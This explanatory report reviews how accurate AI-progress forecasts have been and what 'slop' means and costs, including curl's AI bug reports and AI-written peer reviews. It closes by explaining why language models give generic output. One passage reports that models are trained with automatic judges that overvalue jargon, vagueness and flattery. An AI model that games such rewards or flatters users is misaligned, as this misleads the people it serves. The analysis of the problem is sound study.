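After joining the LEAP panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on time horizons. He predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which looked about right in October, while most panelists expected about three hours.

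Todd blames two errors. First, after progress sped up in 2024, he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores rise when progress is steady. Suppose the odds of a correct answer, *p*/(1 − *p*), double every few months. A model that starts at 2% will then score about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. The first doubling adds two points and the sixth adds 17, so extending the early scores in a straight line produces a forecast that is far too low.

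Some forecasters avoided these mistakes. Epoch AI analyzed a survey, run by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
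|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
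| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, so Todd's "almost everyone" is a little too strong. They were helped by OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time many of them answered. But even this enthusiastic group expected only about half the revenue the companies earned.

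Superforecasters made a similar mistake about 2026. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high. This revenue is the best evidence against the view that models were becoming more impressive without becoming more useful.

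Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Narayanan would have agreed with Todd on this prediction.

### What the companies' leaders promised

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though he thinks only slightly. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

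In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026). AI was not writing 90% of code that September. By December, nine months after the prediction, agents were writing 80% of Karpathy's code, which fits Todd's rule quite well for one very skilled early adopter. Amodei's prediction was much less accurate for programmers in general.

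Sam Altman was more careful, writing in January 2025 that "we may see" the first AI agents go to work that year and "materially change the output of companies" (quoted in Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, 2026). The word "may" makes the claim nearly impossible to refute, but the claim still raised expectations. Newport concludes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that coding agents had no equivalent in other kinds of work. In one case he cites, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a property website.

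Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025 (quoted in Marcus 2025). That forecast failed. Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, so even by his own account the forecast was almost a year too early. Todd's rule is too lenient here. It allows up to three times the forecast period, which would stretch Musk's 20 months to five years and move the deadline to the spring of 2029.

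Amodei's boldest claim still has a year left to come true. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him as saying at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." AI is still far behind humans at physical tasks such as clearing a table, but his case would be much stronger if he meant only work at a computer.

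Overall scorecards look worse for the optimists. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known forecasts and counted four as misses, including the ones above about code, agents and Musk's superhuman AI. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Its grading is also debatable. The fourth miss is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists, which the site scores by employment. The number of American radiologists did rise by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and a hospital can keep hiring radiologists even if a machine does part of their job better.

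### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was unusually easy for skeptics to challenge because its scenario included numbers and dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each number, they divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario, so a score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall score at about 0.65, then raised it to about 0.75 in July.

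Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, up from 72%, but the best scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons are hard to score because the originally published graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model implied and 0.66 times as fast as the published curve showed.

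The overall figure of 0.65 also depends on how they averaged. To their credit, they grouped the predictions into categories first, which gave a less flattering result than a simple average of all the predictions (0.75) or the median (0.84). At 0.65, the scenario's final stretch, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

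The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, but their median dates were later. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by forecasters who had worked on the original timelines and disagreed with them, tracks how those medians changed for the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Eli Lifland's to early 2032. Kokotajlo cited better models of the timeline and slightly slower progress than he had expected.

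In April 2026, both moved their forecasts about a year and a half back towards the present. They now assumed that time horizons doubled every four months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of how capable an AI would have to be to automate coding. FutureSearch moved its forecast only from 2032 to 2031.

In February, Lifland and his colleagues scored AI's contribution to research as behind the scenario's schedule. In November, they put it five months ahead. METR reported that month that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Lifland and his colleagues all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

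These revisions may show forecasters responding to new evidence, as they should. But a date that moves years later and then back again within 18 months must depend heavily on recent events, and we should expect it to move again. Anyone planning around it would be wise to allow for an error of several years in either direction.

### Marcus's predictions

Marcus also publishes dated predictions and grades them himself, which few of his fellow skeptics do. In March 2024 he made seven predictions for the rest of that year, including no huge advance (either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one), price wars, no reliable solution to hallucination, modest profits, and modest lasting corporate use. Marcus (2025), in *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI*, judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3.

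Several of Marcus's predictions were clearly right. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 in 2024, companies cut their prices sharply, and models kept making things up. His prediction of "modest profits" was too optimistic, since OpenAI lost billions of dollars that year. He treated o3 as an asterisk, but it deserves more attention. OpenAI announced it in the last days of December, and it scored far higher than earlier models on both FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1. Marcus could fairly say that nobody outside OpenAI had used it yet. But o3 was the start of faster progress that most forecasters failed to predict, and his prediction of no huge advance in 2024 held only because the public couldn't try o3 until 2025.

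He predicted with high confidence that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and it didn't. That proved him right against Musk, but the prediction wasn't bold, since few forecasters expected AGI that year. He also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the ten tasks that year in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The tasks range from writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize to turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check. No system seems to have managed five by the end of 2025. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and AI now does the proof-conversion task at a very high level.

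Marcus's worst miss was also in mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee how far AI would get in the subject. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, but his estimate still allowed for success, while Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast altogether.

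Marcus was also premature about *AI 2027*. When its authors were pushing back their dates, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. That was a reasonable account of Kokotajlo's view at the time, but it was out of date within a year. Marcus's own prediction, that AGI will not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, runs until January 2029.

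His record is good on products and near-term promises, where he expected companies to deliver less than they said, and much worse on the limits of the technology. The predictions about products and promises are useful to a customer deciding what to buy next year, but his argument about AGI depends on the predictions about limits.

### What a track record can settle

Most of these comparisons use benchmarks because they produce a number on a known date. But benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade, so scores can rise faster than ability at work that is harder to grade. RE-Bench, for instance, is meant to measure AI research ability, but its problems are short and separate and give quick feedback, while real research may involve millions of lines of code. A forecaster could therefore predict every score in the table correctly and still be wrong about AGI.

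Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Two people can both forecast benchmarks well and still disagree about what the benchmarks mean, as Ege Erdil and Lifland did when Erdil thought AGI was decades away.

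Among forecasts of AGI itself, only Musk's guess and a few others like it have reached their target dates. Some of the rest will never be possible to score. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, included "AGI 2027" among its predictions in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, although it grades its predictions every year and had scored the previous ten as two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

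We learn little from a single forecast, even a well-defined one. The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by some date and another gives it 50%.

| | 20% forecast | 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
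| AGI doesn't arrive | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date and another gives it 50%. One will score better, but that may be only weak evidence of who had the better estimate. If we trusted both equally at the start and AGI arrives by then, there is a 71% chance that the second had the better estimate (odds of 0.5 to 0.2). If it doesn't, there is a 62% chance that the first did (0.8 to 0.5). Neither result would justify ignoring later forecasts from whoever scored worse.

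Scoring a forecast as simply right or wrong can mislead. AI Forecast Ledger lists only one hit, a prediction credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky didn't say that it would. When he and Paul Christiano compared probabilities in 2022, he gave at least 16% and Christiano gave 8%, so both thought it unlikely. Yudkowsky's forecast was still the better one, with a Brier score of 0.71 (taking his forecast as 16%) against Christiano's 0.85, where lower is better.

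Telling good forecasters from lucky ones takes many questions. If events happen 20% of the time, a forecaster who always says 20% will average a Brier score of 0.16, and one who always says 50% will score 0.25, where lower is better. The worse forecaster will still score better on one question in five. It takes nearly 30 independent questions before the gap between their averages is twice as large as the typical effect of luck. Questions about AI are far from independent, since one unexpectedly good model can raise the records on FrontierMath, Cybench and METR's tasks in the same month. Thirty such questions may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.

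## What is slop, and what does it cost?

Slop is low-value content, usually mass-produced by AI. Critics use the word for fake photographs on Facebook, padded office reports and descriptions of software bugs that don't exist. Karpathy used it in October 2025 for the code agents wrote when people trusted them with unfamiliar work. Calling AI output slop may mean that it is bad, that there is too much of it, or that the AI behind it isn't very capable. These complaints need different evidence. For example, AI-written bug reports to curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, stopped being bad in 2026, but there were more of them than ever.

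### How the word spread

In the 1700s, "slop" meant soft mud. By the 1800s it meant the kind of food waste farmers feed to pigs, and later anything of little value, according to the German broadcaster DW. People on internet forums seem to have started using it for AI images after the first popular image generators came out in 2022. In *Word: Slop*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2024) found an early printed example in Rolling Stone from January 2024, which described "synthetic information" as the fancy term for AI-generated slop.

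That May, a user on X compared "slop" to "spam", which had become the usual word for unwanted email. Willison (2024), an enthusiastic user of language models, took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* and pointed out that not all AI-generated content is slop, just as not all promotional content is spam. He wanted to reserve the word for mindlessly generated content pushed on people who didn't ask for it. His example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. A month later, a New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *First came ‘spam’. Now, with AI, we’ve got ‘slop’* (2024), explained the word to readers. Its examples included Google's suggestion that glue would help cheese stick to a pizza.

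Dictionaries followed in 2025. In November, a committee at Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year, and the public chose the same term in a separate vote, according to The New Daily's *Macquarie’s word of the year is a load of slop* (2025). Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, and Axios' *"Slop" to the top* (2025) notes that The Economist also chose it. The American Dialect Society's *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* explains that people no longer needed to put "AI" in front of the word. They had also started to use it for anything worthless and mass-produced.

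Definitions of slop differ. Merriam-Webster defines it as "digital content of low quality" that people usually produce in quantity with AI (Fortune, 2025). Macquarie Dictionary leaves out quantity, but adds that slop often contains errors and that the user didn't request it. On his blog, Willison now defines it as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed", which leaves out quality.

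### Three complaints in one word

The simplest complaint about slop is that its content is poor. Anyone can test this by reading some of it, though readers may disagree about its quality.

A separate complaint is that AI makes content so easy to produce that it floods shared spaces such as search results, journal submissions and the inboxes of volunteer projects. In March 2026, the New York Times found that around 40% of the videos YouTube recommended to children appeared to be AI slop. Much of this content comes from people who earn money from attention. Willison cites the journalist Jason Koebler, who traced many of Facebook's strange AI images to people in countries such as India and the Philippines who were exploiting the company's bonus payments to creators. The volume can be a problem even if the individual items are decent, because somebody still has to sort through them.

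The complaint most relevant to AGI is that the systems are less capable than they look. DW comes close to making this complaint when it treats the growing use of "slop" as a recognition that the technology has limits, at least for now. But a piece of slop shows what somebody chose to publish, which may be far from the best the system could do. A website owner who generates a hundred articles in an afternoon and reads none of them may publish a lot of slop, even with an excellent model.

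Cody Kommers and colleagues argued in January 2026 that slop has no exact boundary, only typical features. It looks competent on the surface, takes very little effort to make, and is easy to mass-produce. Because it looks competent, large amounts of it take readers a long time to sort through. Readers used to be able to reject much bad work at a glance, because people who were careless about the content were usually careless about the prose too.

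### Hard cases

The definitions give different answers about some fairly ordinary cases:

| Case | Merriam-Webster | Macquarie | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes a padded article to attract search traffic | No | No | No |
| A manager sends out a good AI report that nobody asked for, without reading it | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives a bad answer to a user's question | Perhaps | No | No |
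| A software project that invites bug reports gets a correct AI report that is far too long | Perhaps | No | No |

All three definitions exclude the padded article because a person wrote it. This is a little arbitrary, since a reader wastes the same ten minutes either way. In *Death by a thousand slops*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), complained of "human slop" and said it affected his team the same way AI slop did. The art curator Francesco D'Isa argues that most human culture has always been slop, and that we remember only a small part of it. He may well be right about old novels, but even the bad ones took months to write.

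Only Willison's definition counts the manager's good report as slop. The staff still have to read the report to find out that it is good, and they have to look out for invented figures because the manager hasn't checked it. Willison objects to the manager's behavior, which he calls rude, and his objection would apply even if models almost never made mistakes.

People can agree that a bug report is accurate but too long and still disagree about whether it is slop. Stenberg refuses to call current reports slop because he thinks the word implies that something is wrong or misleading, and he finds the reports typically accurate, though much too wordy. But several of the experts who helped researchers define slop in 2025 counted wordiness as one of its main signs.

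### Can readers agree on what slop is?

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts to define the word. Six worked in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, and five were writers. The others came from machine learning, engineering, linguistics and philosophy. Nine of the 19 mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors, and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes:

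| Theme | Quality | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Many words carry little information |
| | Relevance | The text doesn't address the question or task |
| Information quality | Factuality | Claims are false or invented |
| | Bias | The text is one-sided, or has no point of view where it needs one |
| Style quality | Structure | Phrases or sentence patterns keep repeating |
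| | Coherence | The parts don't fit together |
| | Tone | The language is stilted, wordy or wrong for the occasion |

In one example from the researchers' guide, someone asks how to improve a marathon time and gets a sentence about the health benefits of running. The sentence is true, but it is slop because it doesn't answer the question.

The experts also described slop written by people. One mentioned the linking words that high-school students keep repeating when they first learn to write essays. Another wouldn't call a rough first draft slop, and objected only to publishing it and wasting a reader's time.

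To test the scheme, the researchers used news articles and short answers to real search queries. Each news story came in a human version, an AI version, and a second AI version written with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. Three copy-editors with 15 to 30 years of experience did most of the annotation. They first said whether a text as a whole was slop, then highlighted the bad passages and labeled what was wrong with each. All three annotated the same 45 articles and 10 answers so the researchers could compare their judgments.

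The editors mostly highlighted the same places. The overlap between the passages that two editors had marked was 0.80 for one pair, 0.67 for another and 0.64 for the last, where 1 would mean that every passage overlapped. But they barely agreed on which texts were slop. The researchers measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

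Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the three pairs of editors, it was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. On average, the editors called 36% of texts slop. Two people who each labeled 36% of texts slop at random would agree on 0.36² + 0.64² = 54% of them. With that baseline, a kappa of 0.11 means agreeing on about 59% of texts, and −0.12 means agreeing on about 48%.

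These results are compatible because marking bad passages and judging a whole article are different tasks. Two editors could mark the same three paragraphs in a twelve-paragraph article and still disagree about whether it is slop, because one thinks three bad paragraphs ruin the article and the other would cut them and publish the rest. The editors in the study also cared about different faults. In the news articles, one editor's verdicts tracked low density, irrelevance, errors and bias, and another's tracked only low density. No single fault reliably predicted the remaining editor's verdicts.

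Shaib and colleagues also suggest that kappa looks low because the editors called so few texts slop. That explains very little, since they called 36% of texts slop, which raises chance agreement only from 50% to 54%. Gwet's AC₁, which is less affected by this problem, was still only 0.07 to 0.21. It was higher for news alone, where one pair of editors reached 0.42.

The agreement on passages is probably weaker than it looks, because that measure doesn't correct for chance. One editor marked about 13 passages per news article, while the others marked about 6 and 4. Judging by the average lengths, the first editor's passages covered roughly a fifth of each article, so some overlap with the other two was bound to occur by chance.

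Texts with more marked passages were more likely to be labeled "slop", with a correlation of 0.63. Some of this correlation comes from the procedure, because the guide told editors to highlight passages if they had already called the text slop, which encouraged them to find more faults in it. Across all the texts, irrelevance was the strongest predictor of the label, followed by low density and poor tone. For search answers, the best predictors were factual errors and bad structure, while for news they were mostly faults of style and usefulness, along with bias.

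The researchers also gave the guide to three language models, including GPT-5. The models labeled between 3% and 8% of the texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. This suggests that a company can't satisfy its customers simply by asking a model to filter out slop. It doesn't show that the models were worse judges, because the editors hardly agreed with each other either.

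### Workslop

Merriam-Webster's examples of slop include "workslop", according to FOX6's *Here's what Merriam-Webster named its word of the year for 2025*. A September 2025 Harvard Business Review article by researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, popularized the word. The researchers defined workslop as AI-generated work that passes for good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward.

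In the researchers' survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. These employees estimated that each incident took them almost two hours to deal with. From those estimates and the employees' salaries, the researchers calculated a cost of $186 a month per affected employee. For a company with 10,000 workers, 41% of them affected, that comes to about $9.2 million a year (4,100 × $186 × 12).

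That total is much less reliable than it sounds. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop, and they often couldn't know whether a colleague had used AI. Three experienced editors with a shared guide could barely agree on which texts were slop, so counts from 1,150 people who had only a short definition should be treated with caution. Respondents also estimated the time from memory, and such estimates can be wrong. METR's programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

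The calculation also counts all useless work as a cost of AI. People sent each other useless memos before ChatGPT, so only the increase should count, and the survey had no earlier figure to compare with. The calculation also ignores the time AI saved the sender. If using AI to write a report saves its author three hours and takes a colleague two extra hours, the company gains an hour, even if the colleague is annoyed. The survey is decent evidence that many employees think they receive such work and resent it, but it doesn't show that AI costs a company $9 million.

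### What it costs to find the good ones

A better way to estimate the burden of slop is to look at places where people have to check everything they receive. The average time to find one good item is the time to check each item divided by the share that are good. If each check takes 30 minutes, finding one good item takes an average of 10 hours when 5% are good and one hour when half are.

Slop can increase the time it takes to find good work even if the share of good items stays the same. Suppose 20 reports arrive, only one of them is good, and 15 are so badly written that a reader can reject each in two minutes. If the other five take half an hour each, finding the good one takes three hours. If AI makes all 20 look professional, the reader has to spend half an hour on each, and the total rises to 10 hours.

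Generating a report takes far less time than reviewing one. By July 2025, curl had paid over $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine security problems, or about $1,100 each. Someone who could generate a report in two minutes, and got paid for one in a hundred, would earn about $330 an hour. Curl's volunteers would spend at least 50 hours on those hundred reports, even if only one volunteer read each.

### Curl's flood of bug reports

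Three or four members of curl's seven-person security team worked on each report, usually for at least 30 minutes each. In early July 2025, Stenberg wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, finding one took at least 30 to 40 hours of the team's time, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl. In 2024, when 15% to 16% of reports were genuine, the same calculation gives about 10 to 13 hours.

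Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 reports as AI slop. Those reports alone can't explain the fall in quality, because removing them would raise the share of genuine reports only from 5% to a little over 6%. He suspected that AI had also helped to write many of the other reports. But even in 2024, roughly five reports in six weren't genuine vulnerabilities, so the team was already spending most of its checking time on reports that led nowhere.

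Earlier in 2025, Stenberg said that the project had not received "a single valid security report done with AI help", as quoted by OSnews. In a talk that LWN covered, he described several remedies he had tried. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped somewhat, but not enough. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

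By then there was evidence that AI could do much better. Slashdot's *AI Slop?* describes how the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI scanning tools in the autumn of 2025 to find about 50 real bugs in curl. Stenberg was impressed, and said the tools seemed to find problems that none of the established ones could detect. The people who had been sending him slop may have used weaker tools, but they also hadn't checked the results.

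Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every security report now involved AI, and the share of genuine vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%. Many of the rest described real bugs that weren't security problems. In a poll he called unscientific, people from other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend.

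Stenberg mainly credits better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Curl had also just stopped paying for reports, which probably discouraged people who sent them hoping for easy money. But that can't explain why so many other projects saw the same change, so he is probably right about the main cause.

Good reports took more work than bad ones. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that his wife had become worried about his working hours. If three or four people each spend 30 minutes on a report, seven reports a week take at least 10 to 14 hours to assess. The team then has to fix every real problem, test the fix and write a public warning. Curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that its developers could rest. Stenberg later wrote that other security teams he belonged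 to had seen no real drop in reports that month.

The work did make curl safer. Its October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one of the most serious in years, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with the company's new scanning service. In November curl received 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once from the same service. The team classed five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labeled problems as vulnerabilities far too readily, and many described problems that no user was likely to run into.

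By the spring of 2026, curl's complaint that AI bug reports were poor had mostly stopped being true, but its complaint about their volume was stronger than ever. People who still cite curl as proof that AI produces worthless bug reports are relying on evidence from 2025.

### Papers nobody has time to read

Scientific publishing has a similar problem but fewer ways to check the work. A bug report can include a short program that triggers the bug, and Stenberg says AI has made such programs much easier to produce. Public health papers rarely include such an easy way to check their claims.

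In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped taking review articles and position papers that a journal or conference hadn't already accepted. Its moderators were getting hundreds of review articles a month, and said most were little more than lists of references with comments. Language models had made such papers quick to write, and the volunteer moderators couldn't assess them all. The new rule moved the checking to journals and conferences, which were also short of reviewers.

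In a 2025 study in Science, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues used preprints posted between 2018 and 2024 to estimate how language models affected researchers' output. After researchers appeared to start using the models, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv and over 50% more on two sites for biology and social science. The additional papers aren't necessarily worse, since the increase was especially large among researchers who probably weren't native English speakers, many of whom may have had good results but struggled to write them up.

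But the study also found that good prose had become a poor guide to good research. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a journal, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. An editor who used to reject badly written papers after a page now has to read further, as in the example of the 20 professional-looking reports.

Some of the growth does look like slop. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Tulsi Suchak and colleagues looked for papers that used NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health, to link a single factor to a single disease, although most diseases have many causes. Journals published about four of these papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. Such papers are easy to automate, because a program can test hundreds of pairs and an author can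 write up whichever ones look significant. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 tests of unrelated pairs will produce about five false discoveries. When the researchers corrected for this in 28 papers about depression, only 13 of the results remained significant. They suspected AI and companies that sell fake papers, but couldn't show who or what had written any particular paper.

Reviewers have started using AI as well. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, analyzed the papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It classified 21% of roughly 76,000 reviews as entirely AI-generated, but only 1% of the papers. Detectors make mistakes, and Pangram benefits from alarming results. If its figures are roughly right, models wrote about 16,000 reviews, and the researchers who received them had to work out whether a person had read their paper.

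## Why do language models produce generic output?

Language models give generic answers largely because their training favors the most typical of many acceptable answers. Many are also trained with automatic judges that overvalue jargon, vagueness and flattery, and the way companies package the models can narrow their output further. Repeated training on model-generated text would also reduce variety, but a model can become generic without it.

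In his interview with Patel, Karpathy said that ChatGPT "only has like three jokes". Each joke looks fine, so people don't notice the repetition until they ask for another. He called such output "silently collapsed", and researchers call the problem mode collapse, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) prints three of the responses to a request for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye,". At the start of all three, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

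### How alike the answers are

Asking models for a single word is the simplest way to measure how generic their output is. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one thing in each of 96 categories, usually eight times each. When the category was trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% were "serendipity".

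For 20 of the categories, earlier researchers had recorded what American students said first. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of the students'. About 14% of students named an orange first when asked for fruits, while the models named one 3 times in 828. The comparison isn't exact, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and the models gave only one, but the difference is large.

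Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. It converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. Its best-known claim was that 25 models' metaphors for time fell into just two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

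*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) checked this claim against answers shared by the original researchers. The river metaphor appeared in 90% of the answers and the weaving metaphor in only 3%, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. The paper also found that the similarity scores exaggerated the problem. Pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the original study had no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

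*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared answers from 23 openly available models with answers from people, in 13 languages. Measured with embeddings, the average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Switching between models therefore closes about half of the gap between a single model and people. A single model's answers were still more alike than people's when the researchers compared strings of letters instead and cut every answer to 500 characters, so the result doesn't depend on the models' wordiness.

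### How preference training narrows the choice

One cause is the training stage that uses human ratings. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards. They also penalize it for moving too far from its original probabilities, to keep it from producing nonsense that happens to score well.

Call the original model's probability for an answer *p*, the new probability *q*, and the answer's real quality *r*. Suppose raters also like familiar text, so the reward is *r* + α log *p*, where α measures how strong that liking is. If the penalty has strength β, training tries to maximize the average, over the new model's answers, of

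*r* + α log *p* − β log(*q*/*p*)

which is the same as *r* + (α + β) log *p* − β log *q*. At the best solution this quantity must be equal for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, the model could gain by moving some probability to the first. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for *q* gives

*q* ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*/β)

If raters don't care about familiarity, α is zero, and equally good answers keep their original proportions. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3, and three equally good answers that started at 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. Raters only need to favor the more familiar of two equally good answers for this shift to happen.

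Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by the probability an untuned model assigned to it. Raters tended to call the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one untuned model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

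This is good evidence that α is positive, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and typical prose may be easier to follow. The researchers also used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. We therefore can't use 0.57 in the formula to predict how much a real model's output narrows.

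### Much of the narrowing comes earlier

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that ratings aren't the main cause. They had Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, continue poems. Diversity, measured as one minus the average similarity, was 45.4% for the untuned model. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the fall came before preference training.

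Parikh found much the same in another open model, OLMo 3.1. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer across all models rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, and hardly changed after that. Part of that rise comes from learning to answer questions at all, which untuned models do badly.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether fine-tuning creates the conventional answers or only brings them out. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model still used a river in 48% of its metaphors for time, and it picked up none of the food comparisons they had included for five topics. It did learn an odd metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times.

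They then tried the untuned model. With a plain prompt, it compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The model had already learned the conventional answer in pre-training, and a few words in the style of an assistant were enough to make it give that answer.

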